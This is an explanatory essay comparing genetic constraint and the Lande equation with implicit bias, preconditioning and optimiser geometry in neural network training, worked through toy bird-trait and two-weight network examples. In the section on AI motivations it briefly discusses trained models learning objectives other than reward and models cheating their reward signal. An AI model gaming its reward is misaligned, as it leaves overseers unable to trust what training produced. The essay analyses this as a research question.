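# Genetic constraint as an analogue for implicit bias and landscape geometry in neural network training

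## What genetic constraint and implicit bias are

Genetic constraint is the way inheritance limits or deflects evolution by natural selection. A population can respond to selection only through differences that parents pass on to offspring, and the amount of this heritable variation usually differs between traits. In machine learning, implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Biologists have studied genetic constraint since the early twentieth century, while research on implicit bias in neural networks began much more recently.

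Genetic constraint and implicit bias both concern how well we can predict what a process produces from what it selects for. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and training favours whatever lowers an error score or raises a reward. If knowing this were enough to predict the result, we could forecast evolution without studying inheritance, and a model's behaviour without studying the details of its training.

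### The phenotypic gambit and its counterpart in AI

In 1984, the theoretical biologist Alan Grafen named the phenotypic gambit, the optimistic working assumption that a researcher can ignore genetic details when predicting which phenotype (observable form or behaviour) selection will produce. Osinga and Marshall describe it as modelling selection on a trait as if a single haploid locus (one gene, with one copy per individual) controlled it. In such a model, offspring resemble their parent and the fittest available variant spreads.

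With one trait, the gambit looks fairly safe. Lehtonen and Otsuka (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective*, derive the change in a trait's average over one generation as the trait's variance, divided by mean fitness, times the slope of fitness with respect to the trait. Variance cannot be negative, so the slope alone determines whether the average rises or falls. Their derivation assumes that offspring inherit the trait exactly and that individuals differ only slightly. Real inheritance is less exact. For example, when individuals with two different versions of a gene are the fittest, as with the sickle-cell gene in malarial regions, no population can consist only of such individuals, because some of their children inherit two copies of the same version.

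Biologists have long disagreed about how much this matters. Grafen's *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* describes a gulf between those who assume that selection leads to something close to optimal fitness and those who deny on theoretical grounds that it usefully optimises any kind of fitness. *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* takes a middle position, arguing that researchers who only want to know a behaviour's adaptive value can do without genetics, but that the gambit gives wrong predictions in some species.

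The matching assumption about AI is that one can treat a trained model as pursuing its training objective, the loss or reward that the training procedure optimises. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, attributes a version of this assumption to many people who work on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and rejects it. If an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward is equivalent to selecting for reaching the goal or for reaching red things. Turner concludes that selecting agents by some quantity does not by itself show that they will try to maximise it.

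*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a later essay, still focuses on selection but adds "implicit priors", its term for everything else that affects which motivations emerge. Examples include habits left over from imitating human text and a tendency toward simpler internal machinery. These priors matter because several very different motivations could earn the maximum reward in training. The follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models that behave identically in training can act in radically different ways once in use.

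The AI assumption is the stronger of the two, because an observer can measure a phenotype but has to infer a learned objective, which is the outcome (if any) toward which a trained model's behaviour tends across situations. A model could do exactly what training rewarded on every training input and still have a different learned objective or none. The closest biological counterpart to the AI assumption is the further habit of reasoning as if an organism were trying to maximise its own fitness.

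### One bird with two traits

*Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird* reports on traits of wild blue tit chicks, including how aggressively they react to handling and how docile they are. Chicks vary partly because of their genes and partly because of their surroundings and chance. Evolution over a few generations depends mostly on the additive genetic variance. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, define this as the part of the variation due to gene effects that add together and pass directly to offspring, independent of context. The G matrix is the table of these variances and of the covariances between traits.

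In the blue tits the genetic correlation between the two traits is −0.75: gene versions that raise aggression tend to lower docility. If one measures each trait in units of its own genetic spread (its additive genetic standard deviation), the G matrix is

| | Aggression | Docility |
|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 1 | −0.75 |
| Docility | −0.75 | 1 |

The selection gradient, written β, is the direction in trait space in which mean fitness rises fastest. It has one entry per trait, the effect of that trait on relative fitness with the other trait held fixed. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande combined the two in 1979:

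Δz = Gβ

Here Δz is the change in the trait averages over one generation. Each trait's average changes by its genetic variance times the selection on it, plus its genetic covariance with the other trait times the selection on that trait.

With the blue tit numbers, selection of strength 0.1 on aggression alone raises aggression by 0.1 and also lowers docility by 0.075. Selection of the same strength on both traits, for more aggression and less docility, changes each by 0.175. Selection for more of both changes each by only 0.025, a seventh as much. The traits evolve most easily towards more aggression with less docility, or the reverse. This direction is gmax, the combination of traits with the most additive genetic variance. *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass* explains that, for any two traits, the direction of greatest resistance is at right angles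 to gmax.

*The adaptive landscape as a conceptual bridge between micro- and macroevolution* (Arnold, Pfrender and Jones, 2001) pictures fitness as a hill over the two traits. A population climbs straight toward the top only when the selection gradient lines up with an axis of the G matrix. Otherwise it takes a curved path. The straight climb is fast along the long axis and slow along the short one.

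One caution about these numbers is that gmax depends on the units. Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, warn that traits on mismatched scales can dominate a G matrix for no biological reason. Another is that selection often holds some traits in place while pushing others. Hansen and Houle use the term "conditional evolvability" for the response that remains. If selection held docility constant, aggression would respond at 1 − 0.75², or about 44%, of its unhindered rate.

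Genetic correlations are hard to estimate, so behavioural ecologists often use the observed correlation between the traits themselves instead. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* calls this narrower substitution a "phenotypic gambit" too. In the blue tits, it worked tolerably for the measured personality traits taken together but failed for this pair, whose observed correlation was only −0.46. Using that figure in the table above would overestimate the response to selection for both traits at once by more than a factor of two.

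One source of genetic covariance is pleiotropy, in which one gene or mutation affects several traits. Pleiotropy can also keep a trait from evolving by making changes to it harmful. Almost all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, however long their necks are, and Pélabon and colleagues cite a proposal that mutations changing the number damage other parts of the body.

The G matrix describes the variation a population already has. The M matrix is the table of trait variances and covariances that new mutations add each generation. Mutational accessibility is how readily random mutation produces a given phenotype from the population's current state. If few mutations make a chick both more aggressive and more docile, that combination has low accessibility, however useful it would be. Development makes some variants more likely than others. According to Pélabon and colleagues, traits differ in their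 capacity to evolve mainly because mutation gives them different amounts of variation.

### One network with two weights

A very small neural network is enough to introduce the terms on the other side. It takes two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights w₁ and w₂ are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Give it a single training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and desired output 5. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, here half the squared error:

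L = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)²

The gradient of the loss, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction, over and over:

θ(next) = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together and η is the step size. With both weights starting at 0 and a step size of 0.1, the first step takes them to 0.5 and 1, and the output rises from 0 to 2.5. Every later step halves the remaining error, and the weights approach 1 and 2.

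Curvature is how fast the slope changes along a direction, and the Hessian matrix gives it for every direction. In this network, the curvature is 5 when the weights move in the proportion 1 to 2, and zero when they move in the proportion 2 to −1, because the output on the training example then stays the same. Curvature limits the step size, and above 0.4 each step overshoots so far that the error grows. Biologists use the same quantity for fitness. Arnold and colleagues equate the strength of stabilising selection, which favours intermediate trait values, with the curvature of the fitness hill at the population's average.

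Weights of 5 and 0 also fit the example perfectly, as do 0 and 2.5 and infinitely many other pairs. But gradient descent starting from zero with a small enough step always approaches 1 and 2, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This tendency is called implicit bias, and it affects the network's outputs on new inputs. For inputs of 1 and 0, the three pairs of weights give outputs of 5, 0 and 1 respectively.

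The bias also depends on how the network is built. Suppose each weight is the product of two parameters and all four parameters start at the same tiny positive value. This network can compute the same functions as before, but with small steps it ends near weights of 0 and 2.5. Each weight now grows in proportion to its current size, so the one attached to the larger input grows faster and fits the example before the other has grown much. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) analyses networks of this family with more than two layers. In the idealised case of infinitely small steps, the starting values determine which solution training reaches. The paper finds that steps of finite size add a correction, which depends on the step size and on the whole path of the parameters.

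### Three meanings of constraint

*Genetic constraints on adaptation* defines genetic constraints as features of inheritance that slow or prohibit adaptation. Slowing adaptation is different from prohibiting it, and many arguments about constraint concern a third effect, a change in where the process ends.

The blue tit matrix implies slower change in some directions. If the fitness landscape is a single smooth hill and its peak doesn't move, this only delays adaptation. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* explains that genetically correlated traits still reach the new optimum, by an indirect route. Likewise, a network whose loss curves steeply in one direction and gently in another still reaches the minimum if training runs long enough. But training may stop before the slow directions have caught up. In a steadily changing environment, a population dies out if the optimum moves faster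 than some maximum rate, and that rate is lowest in directions with little genetic variation.

Genetic constraint completely prevents change in a direction only if the genetic variance in that direction is exactly zero. If the blue tits' genetic correlation were −1, no strength of selection could make chicks both more aggressive and more docile. Such a barrier may be temporary, since mutation and migration can bring in new variation. Training also never moves the small network's weights along its flat direction, but this is because the loss has no slope there, whereas the birds would be under selection to change and lack the genetic variation to respond. A closer match is a parameter that the engineers have frozen, or a function that the network cannot represent. For example, this network outputs 0 whenever both inputs are 0, however it is trained.

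The strongest claim is that genetic constraint changes a population's final state. Unequal speeds of evolution in different directions are not enough to do this on a landscape with a single fixed peak. The final state can differ if the landscape has many peaks, and *The emotion system promotes diversity and evolvability* notes that populations in the same physical environment may end on different ones. It can also differ if the optimum keeps moving, because genetic correlation can then pull a population permanently to one side of the optimum's path. Biologists call this the flying-kite effect.

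The closest analogue to implicit bias is a ridge of equally good outcomes. If the chicks' fitness depended only on aggression plus twice docility, and was highest when that total was 5 units above its present average, a population with equal genetic variances and no covariance would climb to 1 for aggression and 2 for docility, the same values the small network reached. With the blue tit matrix, assuming it stays constant, docility would rise by 3.125 and aggression would fall by 1.25, even though selection favoured an increase in both. Fitness is the same at both end points. A population stranded on a lower peak instead resembles a training run stuck at a high loss, which implicit bias does not describe because it concerns solutions that fit equally well.

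### The four proposed pairings

The analogy between evolution and training rests on four correspondences.

- G matrix anisotropy, meaning unequal genetic variance in different directions, pairs with implicit bias and uneven learning speed. In the Lande equation G acts as a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the gradient before a step is taken. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a single number, so any unevenness has to come from the shape of the loss and from how the parameters produce the outputs. The pairing also joins speed and final solution, which need not go together.
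- Pleiotropy pairs with shared parameters. Training the small network on inputs 1 and 2 also moved its output for inputs 1 and 0, from 0 to 1, because both outputs use w₁. The tangent kernel measures such side effects between every pair of outputs.
- Mutational accessibility pairs with the ease of reaching a function, whether by picking parameters at random or by training. Mutations arise without regard to their usefulness, while a gradient step already points downhill on the loss, so the two ways of measuring ease may disagree.
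- Historical contingency, the lasting effect of past events on where a population ends up, pairs with path dependence, the dependence of the final result on starting point, chance or order of events. Started at weights of 5 and 0, the small network never moves at all. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a larger case: a model penalised early on for one way of cheating its reward may never try a subtler version that would have paid. The essay concedes that if training works like this in general, its own method will not be much help in predicting motivations.

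## What the equations of selection and gradient descent share

Selection acts on traits through the genes that parents pass on, much as gradient descent changes a network's outputs through its parameters. The two equations of change have the same form because both processes act indirectly. The match is close for a single small step but less informative about many steps, because the matrices in the two equations change for different reasons.

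### From the Price equation to the Lande equation

In 1970, George Price published an identity for the change in an average from one generation to the next. Let w be an individual's fitness divided by the population's mean fitness, so that w averages 1. Let the offspring of an individual with trait value z average z + δ. The next generation's average counts each parent in proportion to w, so it equals E[w(z + δ)], where E means the average over parents. Subtracting the old average, E[z], gives

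Δz = Cov(w, z) + E[wδ]

The covariance appears because Cov(w, z) = E[wz] − E[w]E[z] and E[w] = 1. The identity requires no assumptions about genes. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, treats it as only a notation for change.

To reach the Lande equation, assume that offspring resemble their parents on average, which removes the last term. Then fit a straight-line regression of fitness on the traits:

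w = 1 + βᵀ(z − z̄) + error

Here z̄ lists the trait averages, and βᵀ(z − z̄) adds up each trait's slope times its deviation from average. The error in a regression is uncorrelated with the traits, so it drops out of the covariance and leaves

Δz = Cov(z, z)β

With exact inheritance, that is the Lande equation. In real organisms, offspring inherit only the additive genetic part of their parents' deviations from the mean, so G replaces the covariance of the measured traits. This replacement is valid if all the variables are normally distributed and genes affect fitness only through the measured traits. An unmeasured trait that affects fitness and shares genes with the measured ones would make it invalid.

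One can always calculate the regression slopes, so β is a sound summary of one generation of selection. Using β as the slope of a fitness landscape as well is an approximation. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, makes this approximation by expanding fitness around the population's average. The next correction depends on the skewness of the trait distribution and vanishes if the distribution is symmetric. Frank instead lets the variance shrink, so the regression slopes converge to the gradient.

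### One matrix form for genes and parameters

Suppose that a genotype is a list of numbers and that traits respond smoothly to it. Let J be the table with a row for each trait and a column for each gene, whose entries give the change in the trait per unit change in the gene. Near the population's average, an individual's trait deviations are J times its genotype deviations. If Σ is the covariance table of the genotypes, then

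G = JΣJᵀ

Vanchurin gives this formula assuming that traits respond almost linearly over the range of variation present. J represents pleiotropy, since a gene that affects two traits has two non-zero entries in its column. Σ represents the population's current variation.

For a network, let f list the outputs of interest, including outputs on inputs that are not in the training data. J now has a row for each output and a column for each parameter. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient with respect to the parameters is

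∇L = Jᵀ∇_f L

where ∇_f L is the gradient with respect to the outputs. A step with preconditioner P changes the parameters by −ηP∇L. If the step is small, the outputs change by J times that amount. Writing u for −∇_f L, the change in outputs that would lower the loss fastest, we get

Δf ≈ ηJPJᵀu

The two results line up term by term:

| Population | Network |
|---|---|
| Trait averages | Outputs |
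| Selection gradient, β | Loss gradient with its sign reversed, u |
| Genotypes | Parameters |
| Genotype covariance, Σ | Step size times preconditioner, ηP |
| G matrix, JΣJᵀ | ηJPJᵀ |

In plain gradient descent, P is the identity matrix, so the product is JJᵀ, the tangent kernel. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) credits Jacot and colleagues (2018), among others, with the "neural tangent kernel regime", a way of scaling networks that keeps gradients and training stable as the number of parameters grows.

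The small network with two weights shows what the kernel does. For inputs 1 and 2, and for inputs 1 and 0, the rows of J are (1, 2) and (1, 0). The kernel is therefore

| | Output for 1, 2 | Output for 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for 1, 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Output for 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first output enters the loss, so u starts at (5, 0). With a step size of 0.1, the first output rises by 2.5 and the second by 0.5, even though the second has a zero entry in u. Biologists call the equivalent side effect on a trait a correlated response. All of a network's outputs on inputs outside its training data change in this way, because the loss does not include them.

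### A trait that rises against selection

A correlated response can also outweigh direct selection, as it did for aggression in the ridge example. Take two traits with this G matrix:

| | Trait 1 | Trait 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trait 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Trait 2 | 0.8 | 1 |

If β is (1, −0.5), selection favours more of trait 1 and less of trait 2. The response is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 in trait 1 and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 in trait 2, so trait 2 increases even though selection favours less of it.

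Two genes are enough to produce this matrix. Suppose they vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and that trait 1 equals the first gene's value while trait 2 is 0.8 times the first gene's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Selection on the first gene is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, because the gene helps through trait 1 and hurts through trait 2. Selection on the second gene is −0.3. The gene averages therefore change by 0.6 and −0.3, and trait 2 changes by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.3, which is again 0.3.

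Suppose a network has two outputs with parameter gradients (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their tangent kernel is the same matrix, because 0.8² + 0.6² is 1. If the loss falls when the first output rises or the second falls, in the same proportions as before, a step of size 0.1 moves the parameters by 0.06 and −0.03. This raises the first output by 0.06 and the second by 0.03.

To a first approximation, relative fitness still increases by βᵀGβ, which here is 0.6 from trait 1 minus 0.15 from trait 2, or 0.45. This total can never be negative, since no combination of traits has a negative variance. Without the covariance, it would have been 1.25.

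A different population could have the same G matrix without pleiotropy. If each gene affected only one trait, but individuals with a high value of one gene tended to have a high value of the other, Σ would contain the 0.8 and J would be the identity matrix. The response in the next generation would be the same. Similarly, a preconditioner can link a network's outputs even if they share no parameters. So we can't tell from G alone why two traits move together, or from the network's matrix alone why two outputs do.

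Whether an algorithm counts as preconditioned also depends partly on the choice of coordinates. *Geometric Learning Dynamics* (Vanchurin, 2025) models evolution as random jumps that survive with a probability depending on the change in fitness. If the jumps are small, the average change is their covariance matrix times the fitness gradient, which is the Lande equation again. But because that matrix is constant, a change of variables can turn it into the identity, and the process becomes plain stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent with random noise). In the two-trait example, the sum and the difference of the traits have no genetic covariance, and after rescaling they would evolve straight up the fitness gradient. Trait 2 still increases, though, so the deflection still matters if that is the trait we care about.

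### A shared limit on step size

The two equations also have the same stability limit. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, treats the Lande equation as a gradient step with a changing preconditioner. In continuous time, changes in G can slow a population's approach to a fitness peak but cannot make the peak unstable. When generations are discrete, a population can overshoot the peak. Ridenhour proves that a peak remains stable if the genetic variance along gmax never exceeds 2 divided by a bound on the curvature of log mean fitness nearby. The same rule gives the small network, whose curvature is 5, a step-size limit of 0.4.

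With one trait and constant curvature, the proportional change in a population's distance from the peak each generation depends only on the product of genetic variance and curvature. When the product is 0.5, the distance halves every generation. At 1.7, the population overshoots the peak each time but still gets closer, and at 2.2 it overshoots and lands farther away each time. In Ridenhour's example with two peaks, a population starts near one peak with enough variance to jump across the valley in the first generation, then settles on the other peak.

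Organisms may not get near this limit. Suppose fitness follows a bell curve with variance ω² around its peak, and the trait is normally distributed with variance V. The curvature of log mean fitness is then 1/(ω² + V). Genetic variance can't exceed V, so its product with the curvature is always below 1 and the population never overshoots. In neural network training, engineers can set the step size high enough to overshoot.

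### General laws of learning

Frank extends the comparison from gradient descent to most optimisation algorithms. In his force-metric-bias law, any update is a metric times a force, plus a bias, plus noise. The metric times the force is the covariance term of the Price equation, rewritten as a covariance matrix times regression slopes. The bias is the δ term, which covers changes in the values themselves. When the population narrows to a single point, as in ordinary training, the slopes become gradients and another matrix must replace the covariance matrix.

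Different choices of metric and bias give different algorithms. Using a constant multiple of the identity matrix as the metric gives gradient descent. Using the inverse of the Hessian gives Newton's method, which takes longer steps where the loss curves less. Adam, a widely used optimiser for neural networks, has a metric that rescales each parameter separately and a bias made of momentum, a running average of past gradients.

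Frank presents the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, which makes it general but also means that no observation could count against it. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the law is taxonomic rather than generative, because one can use it to label the parts of an algorithm but not to work out which evolutionary process, if any, would carry the algorithm out. Grimmer's main example is the noise term, which Frank adds to complete the law without deriving it from genetic drift (random change in a population's make-up from chance differences in who reproduces).

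Grimmer starts from a population instead. It reproduces asexually, fitness doesn't depend on what the other members are like, and mutation is equally likely in every direction of genotype space. A narrow, bell-shaped group of genotypes within it moves by its own covariance matrix times the gradient of log fitness, and mutation widens it a little each generation. To keep the group narrow, the modeller goes on to follow a randomly chosen part of it. The random choice shifts the average, and the covariance of that shift equals exactly the variance removed. The noise in each step is therefore

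noise covariance = mutational variance − growth in the group's covariance

The variance of the noise equals the mutational variance when the learning rate is constant and exceeds it when the rate falls. The rate can't rise by more than the mutational variance per generation, because the noise can't have a negative variance.

Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent and many approximations to Newton's method faithfully simulate this kind of evolution once they include the right noise. For this to hold, the steps must be small compared with the curvature of log fitness, and the preconditioner must not depend on the gradient at the current point.

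Adam doesn't match selection because it has momentum. When the gradient is zero, Adam keeps moving in its previous direction, whereas a population without selection moves only by drift. Grimmer's repair removes the momentum and gives the population extra variance along the direction of past gradients. This variance amplifies a current gradient that points the same way and has no effect on one at right angles to it. For the match to hold, Adam's rescaling of each parameter must also use only past gradients.

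Grimmer compared the methods on a standard test function, a narrow, curving ridge. The original and repaired versions of Adam both passed. Gradient ascent with equal variance in all directions needed that variance to stay at about 3 × 10⁻⁶, well below the mutational variance of 10⁻⁴, so its movement was mostly random.

These proofs have little bearing on the G matrices of real populations. In Grimmer's framework, the preconditioner describes the part of the population the modeller chooses to follow, and Grimmer sees no general reason for a lineage's variance to evolve toward any particular optimiser's preconditioner. Each run also corresponds to only one lineage, so recovering the whole population's evolution takes many runs, each weighted by the fitness it accumulates.

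In Vanchurin's 2026 paper, the learning algorithm that evolution resembles depends on how the genotype covariance relates to the covariance of random fluctuations in the fitness gradient. One relation gives stochastic gradient descent and another gives something like Adam. Vanchurin notes that nobody has measured the fluctuations directly, so it remains open which algorithm is the better match. The underlying equation also moves each genotype up the fitness gradient, whereas in nature genotypes stay as they are and some leave more copies than others.

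### Random mutation that follows the gradient on average

A much simpler model shows how selection can follow a gradient without calculating it. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, analyses a genetic algorithm in which one parent produces several randomly mutated offspring. The best offspring replaces the parent unless the parent is better.

Each mutation has a part along the loss gradient and a part perpendicular to it. If mutations are small, only the part along the gradient affects the loss, so selection favours mutations that go downhill. Selection does not act on the perpendicular part, which averages out to zero but remains as noise. Whitelam shows that the average movement is normalised gradient descent, in which the gradient sets the direction of the step but not its length.

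Whitelam tested this on a network with 241 parameters that learned a sine curve from ten points. The average of 480 runs followed normalised gradient descent until the gradient became so small that the curvature mattered over the length of a mutation.

The noise makes the algorithm slower than gradient descent. For the version with one offspring, Whitelam estimates the slowdown as 2π times the effective rank of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest. The sharpest direction alone limits the step size of gradient descent, while curvature in every direction limits the size of useful random mutations. If a million directions were equally curved, the effective rank would be a million. If the curvatures fell off as 1, 1/2^1.3, 1/3^1.3 and so on, the effective rank would never exceed about 3.9 and the slowdown would level off at about 25. Curvature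 in neural networks is often concentrated in a few directions. Whitelam calls the estimate a scaling argument rather than a proof, because it assumes a fixed Hessian with positive curvature in every direction.

This model contains no genetic constraint because mutation is equally likely in every direction. If mutations instead tend to be larger in some directions, the same argument gives an average step proportional to the M matrix times the gradient, where both are defined for the numbers that mutate. A population of one has no standing variation, so M takes the place of G in the Lande equation.

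The conditions for selection to act as unbiased gradient descent are easy to list for models of this type:

- The fitness function stays fixed.
- Genomes are lists of continuous numbers with a fixed length.
- Mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction.
- A single parent founds each generation, and genes never mix between lineages.

The average change also follows the gradient if we replace the last condition with nearly its opposite, that genes eventually mix throughout a large population. Each small mutation then spreads or dies out according to its own effect on fitness.

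Even then, only the average directions match. The length of the steps depends on the selection rule, and the noise differs. Training usually estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch. If each example pushes two parameters in the same direction, with some examples pushing both up and others pushing both down, minibatch noise always moves the two together, whereas mutation that is equally likely in every direction moves them independently.

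### Two meanings of curvature

Frank describes the metric in most of these algorithms as an inverse curvature and compares the covariance matrix in the Lande equation with the inverse Hessian in Newton's method. However, the curvature in Newton's method is that of the loss, while the curvature in the Lande equation is that of the trait distribution. A narrow bell curve bends sharply at the top and has a small variance.

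For a normal distribution, the inverse of the covariance matrix equals the curvature of the negative log density. This is true for any fitness landscape, even a flat one. Calling G an inverse curvature therefore describes the distribution of genetic values, and measuring G does not measure the curvature of the fitness landscape.

The term "natural gradient" is similarly ambiguous. It is the direction that improves performance most for a given change in a probability distribution, found by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. For the mean of a normal distribution, the inverse Fisher matrix is the covariance matrix, so with exact inheritance and normally distributed traits, the Lande equation is natural gradient ascent on log mean fitness. The distribution here is that of traits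 in the population, whereas in neural network training it is usually that of the model's predictions, which gives a different matrix.

Vanchurin also uses a maximum entropy argument to identify the inverse of the covariance matrix with a metric. The argument starts from coordinates in which all directions are equivalent and takes the distribution with the highest entropy for a given average squared distance from its centre. That distribution varies equally in all directions, so its covariance matches the inverse metric in those coordinates and in any others. This match follows from the argument's assumptions, not from data on populations.

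In one special case, selection does something close to shaping G to fit the landscape. Shir and Yehudayoff (2018), in *On the Covariance-Hessian Relation in Evolution Strategies*, study an algorithm that mutates equally in all directions on a quadratic landscape and keeps the best offspring. They prove that the covariance matrix of these winners becomes proportional to the inverse Hessian as the number of offspring grows. They acknowledge that their model does not precisely match the situations in which people use such algorithms.

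In Grimmer's model, near a peak where log fitness has curvature h in some direction, one generation of selection reduces the variance in that direction from V to V/(1 + hV), and mutation then adds an amount m. If m is small, mutation and selection balance when V is about √(m/h). For the same m, a direction with 100 times the curvature therefore has a tenth of the variance, whereas Newton's method would require a hundredth. The population would match Newton's method only if the variance in the M matrix were inversely proportional to the curvature in each direction.

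### Where the identity ends

The largest difference between G and P also comes from the balance between selection and mutation. G is a property of a population, and selection depletes it. If V and h are both 1 and there is no mutation, the variance falls to a half after one generation and a third after two. Frank points out that the population then responds less in the direction that selection favours, and that mutation may take a long time to restore the variance.

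An engineer chooses P, or a rule for updating it. In plain gradient descent, P stays the same however far the parameters move. Adam shrinks its steps for parameters with large recent gradients, which looks a little like selection using up variance, but the engineer can change the formula or reset it at any time. J can change in both settings, because a gene's effects may depend on the rest of the genome and a parameter's effects depend on the other parameters.

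A single training run has no counterpart to recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction, so no similar process breaks up the links between parameters in P. Recombination changes Σ but not J, so the two populations that had the same G matrix in the two-trait example come to have different ones. The covariance of 0.8 survives if it comes from pleiotropy, but if it comes from an association between genes on different chromosomes, random mating halves it each generation, leaving 0.2 after two generations unless selection rebuilds it.

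A finite population also drifts. When N parents reproduce, chance shifts the trait averages by a random amount with covariance of about G/N, even on a flat fitness landscape. A training run has a single set of parameters, so there is no sampling of parents. Its minibatch noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual training examples, and disappears if the network fits every example perfectly. A population on a ridge of equally fit trait combinations would therefore keep wandering along it, while a network that had reached a perfect fit would stop.

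Mutations are discrete changes to DNA, so Vanchurin has to interpolate between genotypes to create a continuous space where slopes are defined, and notes that there is more than one way to do this. This continuous approximation is reasonable for a trait that depends on many genes with small effects, but poor for a single mutation with a large effect, which can carry a lineage across a fitness valley that no series of small uphill steps would cross.

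## Solvable models of learning speed and final solution

When a population or network changes in small, continuous steps, one can often calculate how fast it approaches an optimum and, if several optima are equally good, which one it reaches. Both depend on the metric that multiplies the gradient, which is G for a population and ηP for a network.

### Speed near a single optimum

Close to an optimum, the slope is the curvature times the distance still to go. Let e list the remaining gaps between the current values and the best ones. Let H be the Hessian of the loss or, for a population, the Hessian of log mean fitness with its sign reversed. The update rules become

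e(next) = (I − GH)e for a population

e(next) = (I − ηPH)e for a network

where I is the identity matrix. If the metric and the curvature share the same axes, the rule for a single trait applies along each axis: the fraction of the gap that closes per step is the metric times the curvature. Otherwise, the eigenvectors of the product matrix take the place of those axes.

Suppose a loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and plain gradient descent uses a step size of 0.01. In the steep direction, the step size times the curvature is 1, so the error vanishes in one step. In the shallow direction, it is 0.01, so each step leaves 99% of the error, which takes about 69 steps to halve.

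All the unevenness in that example comes from the curvature. A population can also progress unevenly toward a round peak if its genetic variances differ. Suppose the curvature is 1 for both traits and the genetic variances are 0.4 and 0.04, with no covariance. A population that starts one unit short of the peak in both traits closes 92% of the gap in the first trait after five generations, but only 18% of the gap in the second. After 100 generations, it has closed 98% of the gap in the second trait.

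The path therefore bends toward gmax at first and later turns toward the peak. Schluter (2024), in *Variable success in linking micro- and macroevolution*, explains that the bias may last longer when there are several peaks, because the population may climb whichever peak lies along gmax.

The path alone does not show which matrix causes the unevenness. Equal genetic variances of 0.4 with curvatures of 1 and 0.1 would give the same path, because the path depends only on the product of variance and curvature. A biologist has to estimate G separately, from the resemblance between relatives, whereas an engineer already knows P and can remove the unevenness with Newton's method.

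### Destination on a ridge

Now suppose that every point with z₁ + z₂ = 1 is equally good and that the process starts at the origin. The gradient always pushes both coordinates equally, so plain gradient descent ends at (0.5, 0.5). A diagonal metric with entries 4 and 1 moves the first coordinate four times as far as the second, so the process ends at (0.8, 0.2). Doubling the metric would speed up the approach without changing the endpoint, provided the steps remain stable.

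This is implicit bias in its simplest form, and the blue tits' G matrix had the same effect on their ridge of equal fitness. The inverse of the metric defines a squared distance, here z₁²/4 + z₂², and the endpoint is the point on the ridge nearest to the start by that measure. The squared distance is 0.2 to (0.8, 0.2) and about 0.31 to (0.5, 0.5).

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves this for linear models with squared error and any fixed metric, provided training reaches zero loss. The final solution depends on the starting point but not on the step size or the choice of minibatches.

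Selection reduces the variance in a population, but this does not move the endpoint if the traits are normally distributed and the ridge has a bell-shaped cross-section. Selection on z₁ + z₂ shrinks the response to further selection on that sum but preserves its 4 to 1 proportions. New mutations can change these proportions. If the mutations add equal variance to both traits, the population ends up somewhere between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5).

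Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimiser affects only speed in convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped, but also affects which minimum a neural network reaches. The ridge is an exception to the claim about convex problems. Its loss is convex, but the metric determines where training ends because the minimum isn't unique.

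*How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) gives a nonlinear example with a single ReLU unit, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The target depends equally on every input direction when each is measured in units of its spread, so the best weights form a sphere in those units. Training reaches the same minimum loss with every preconditioner in the family studied, but the preconditioner affects which input directions the trained unit relies on.

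### Metrics that change during training

In most networks, the metric that acts on the outputs changes as the parameters move. Mirror descent is one of the few cases with a changing metric that theorists can solve. It starts from a convex function ψ and applies each gradient step to the slope of ψ instead of to the weights themselves:

∇ψ(w(next)) = ∇ψ(w) − η∇L(w)

For small steps, this amounts to using the inverse of ψ's Hessian as the metric. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that if mirror descent starts at the minimum of ψ and reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest ψ. If an algorithm instead multiplies the gradient by the same changing metric and takes finite steps, the endpoint depends on the step size. So if G changes with a population's trait averages, stronger selection could take the population to a different point on a ridge as well as speed its approach.

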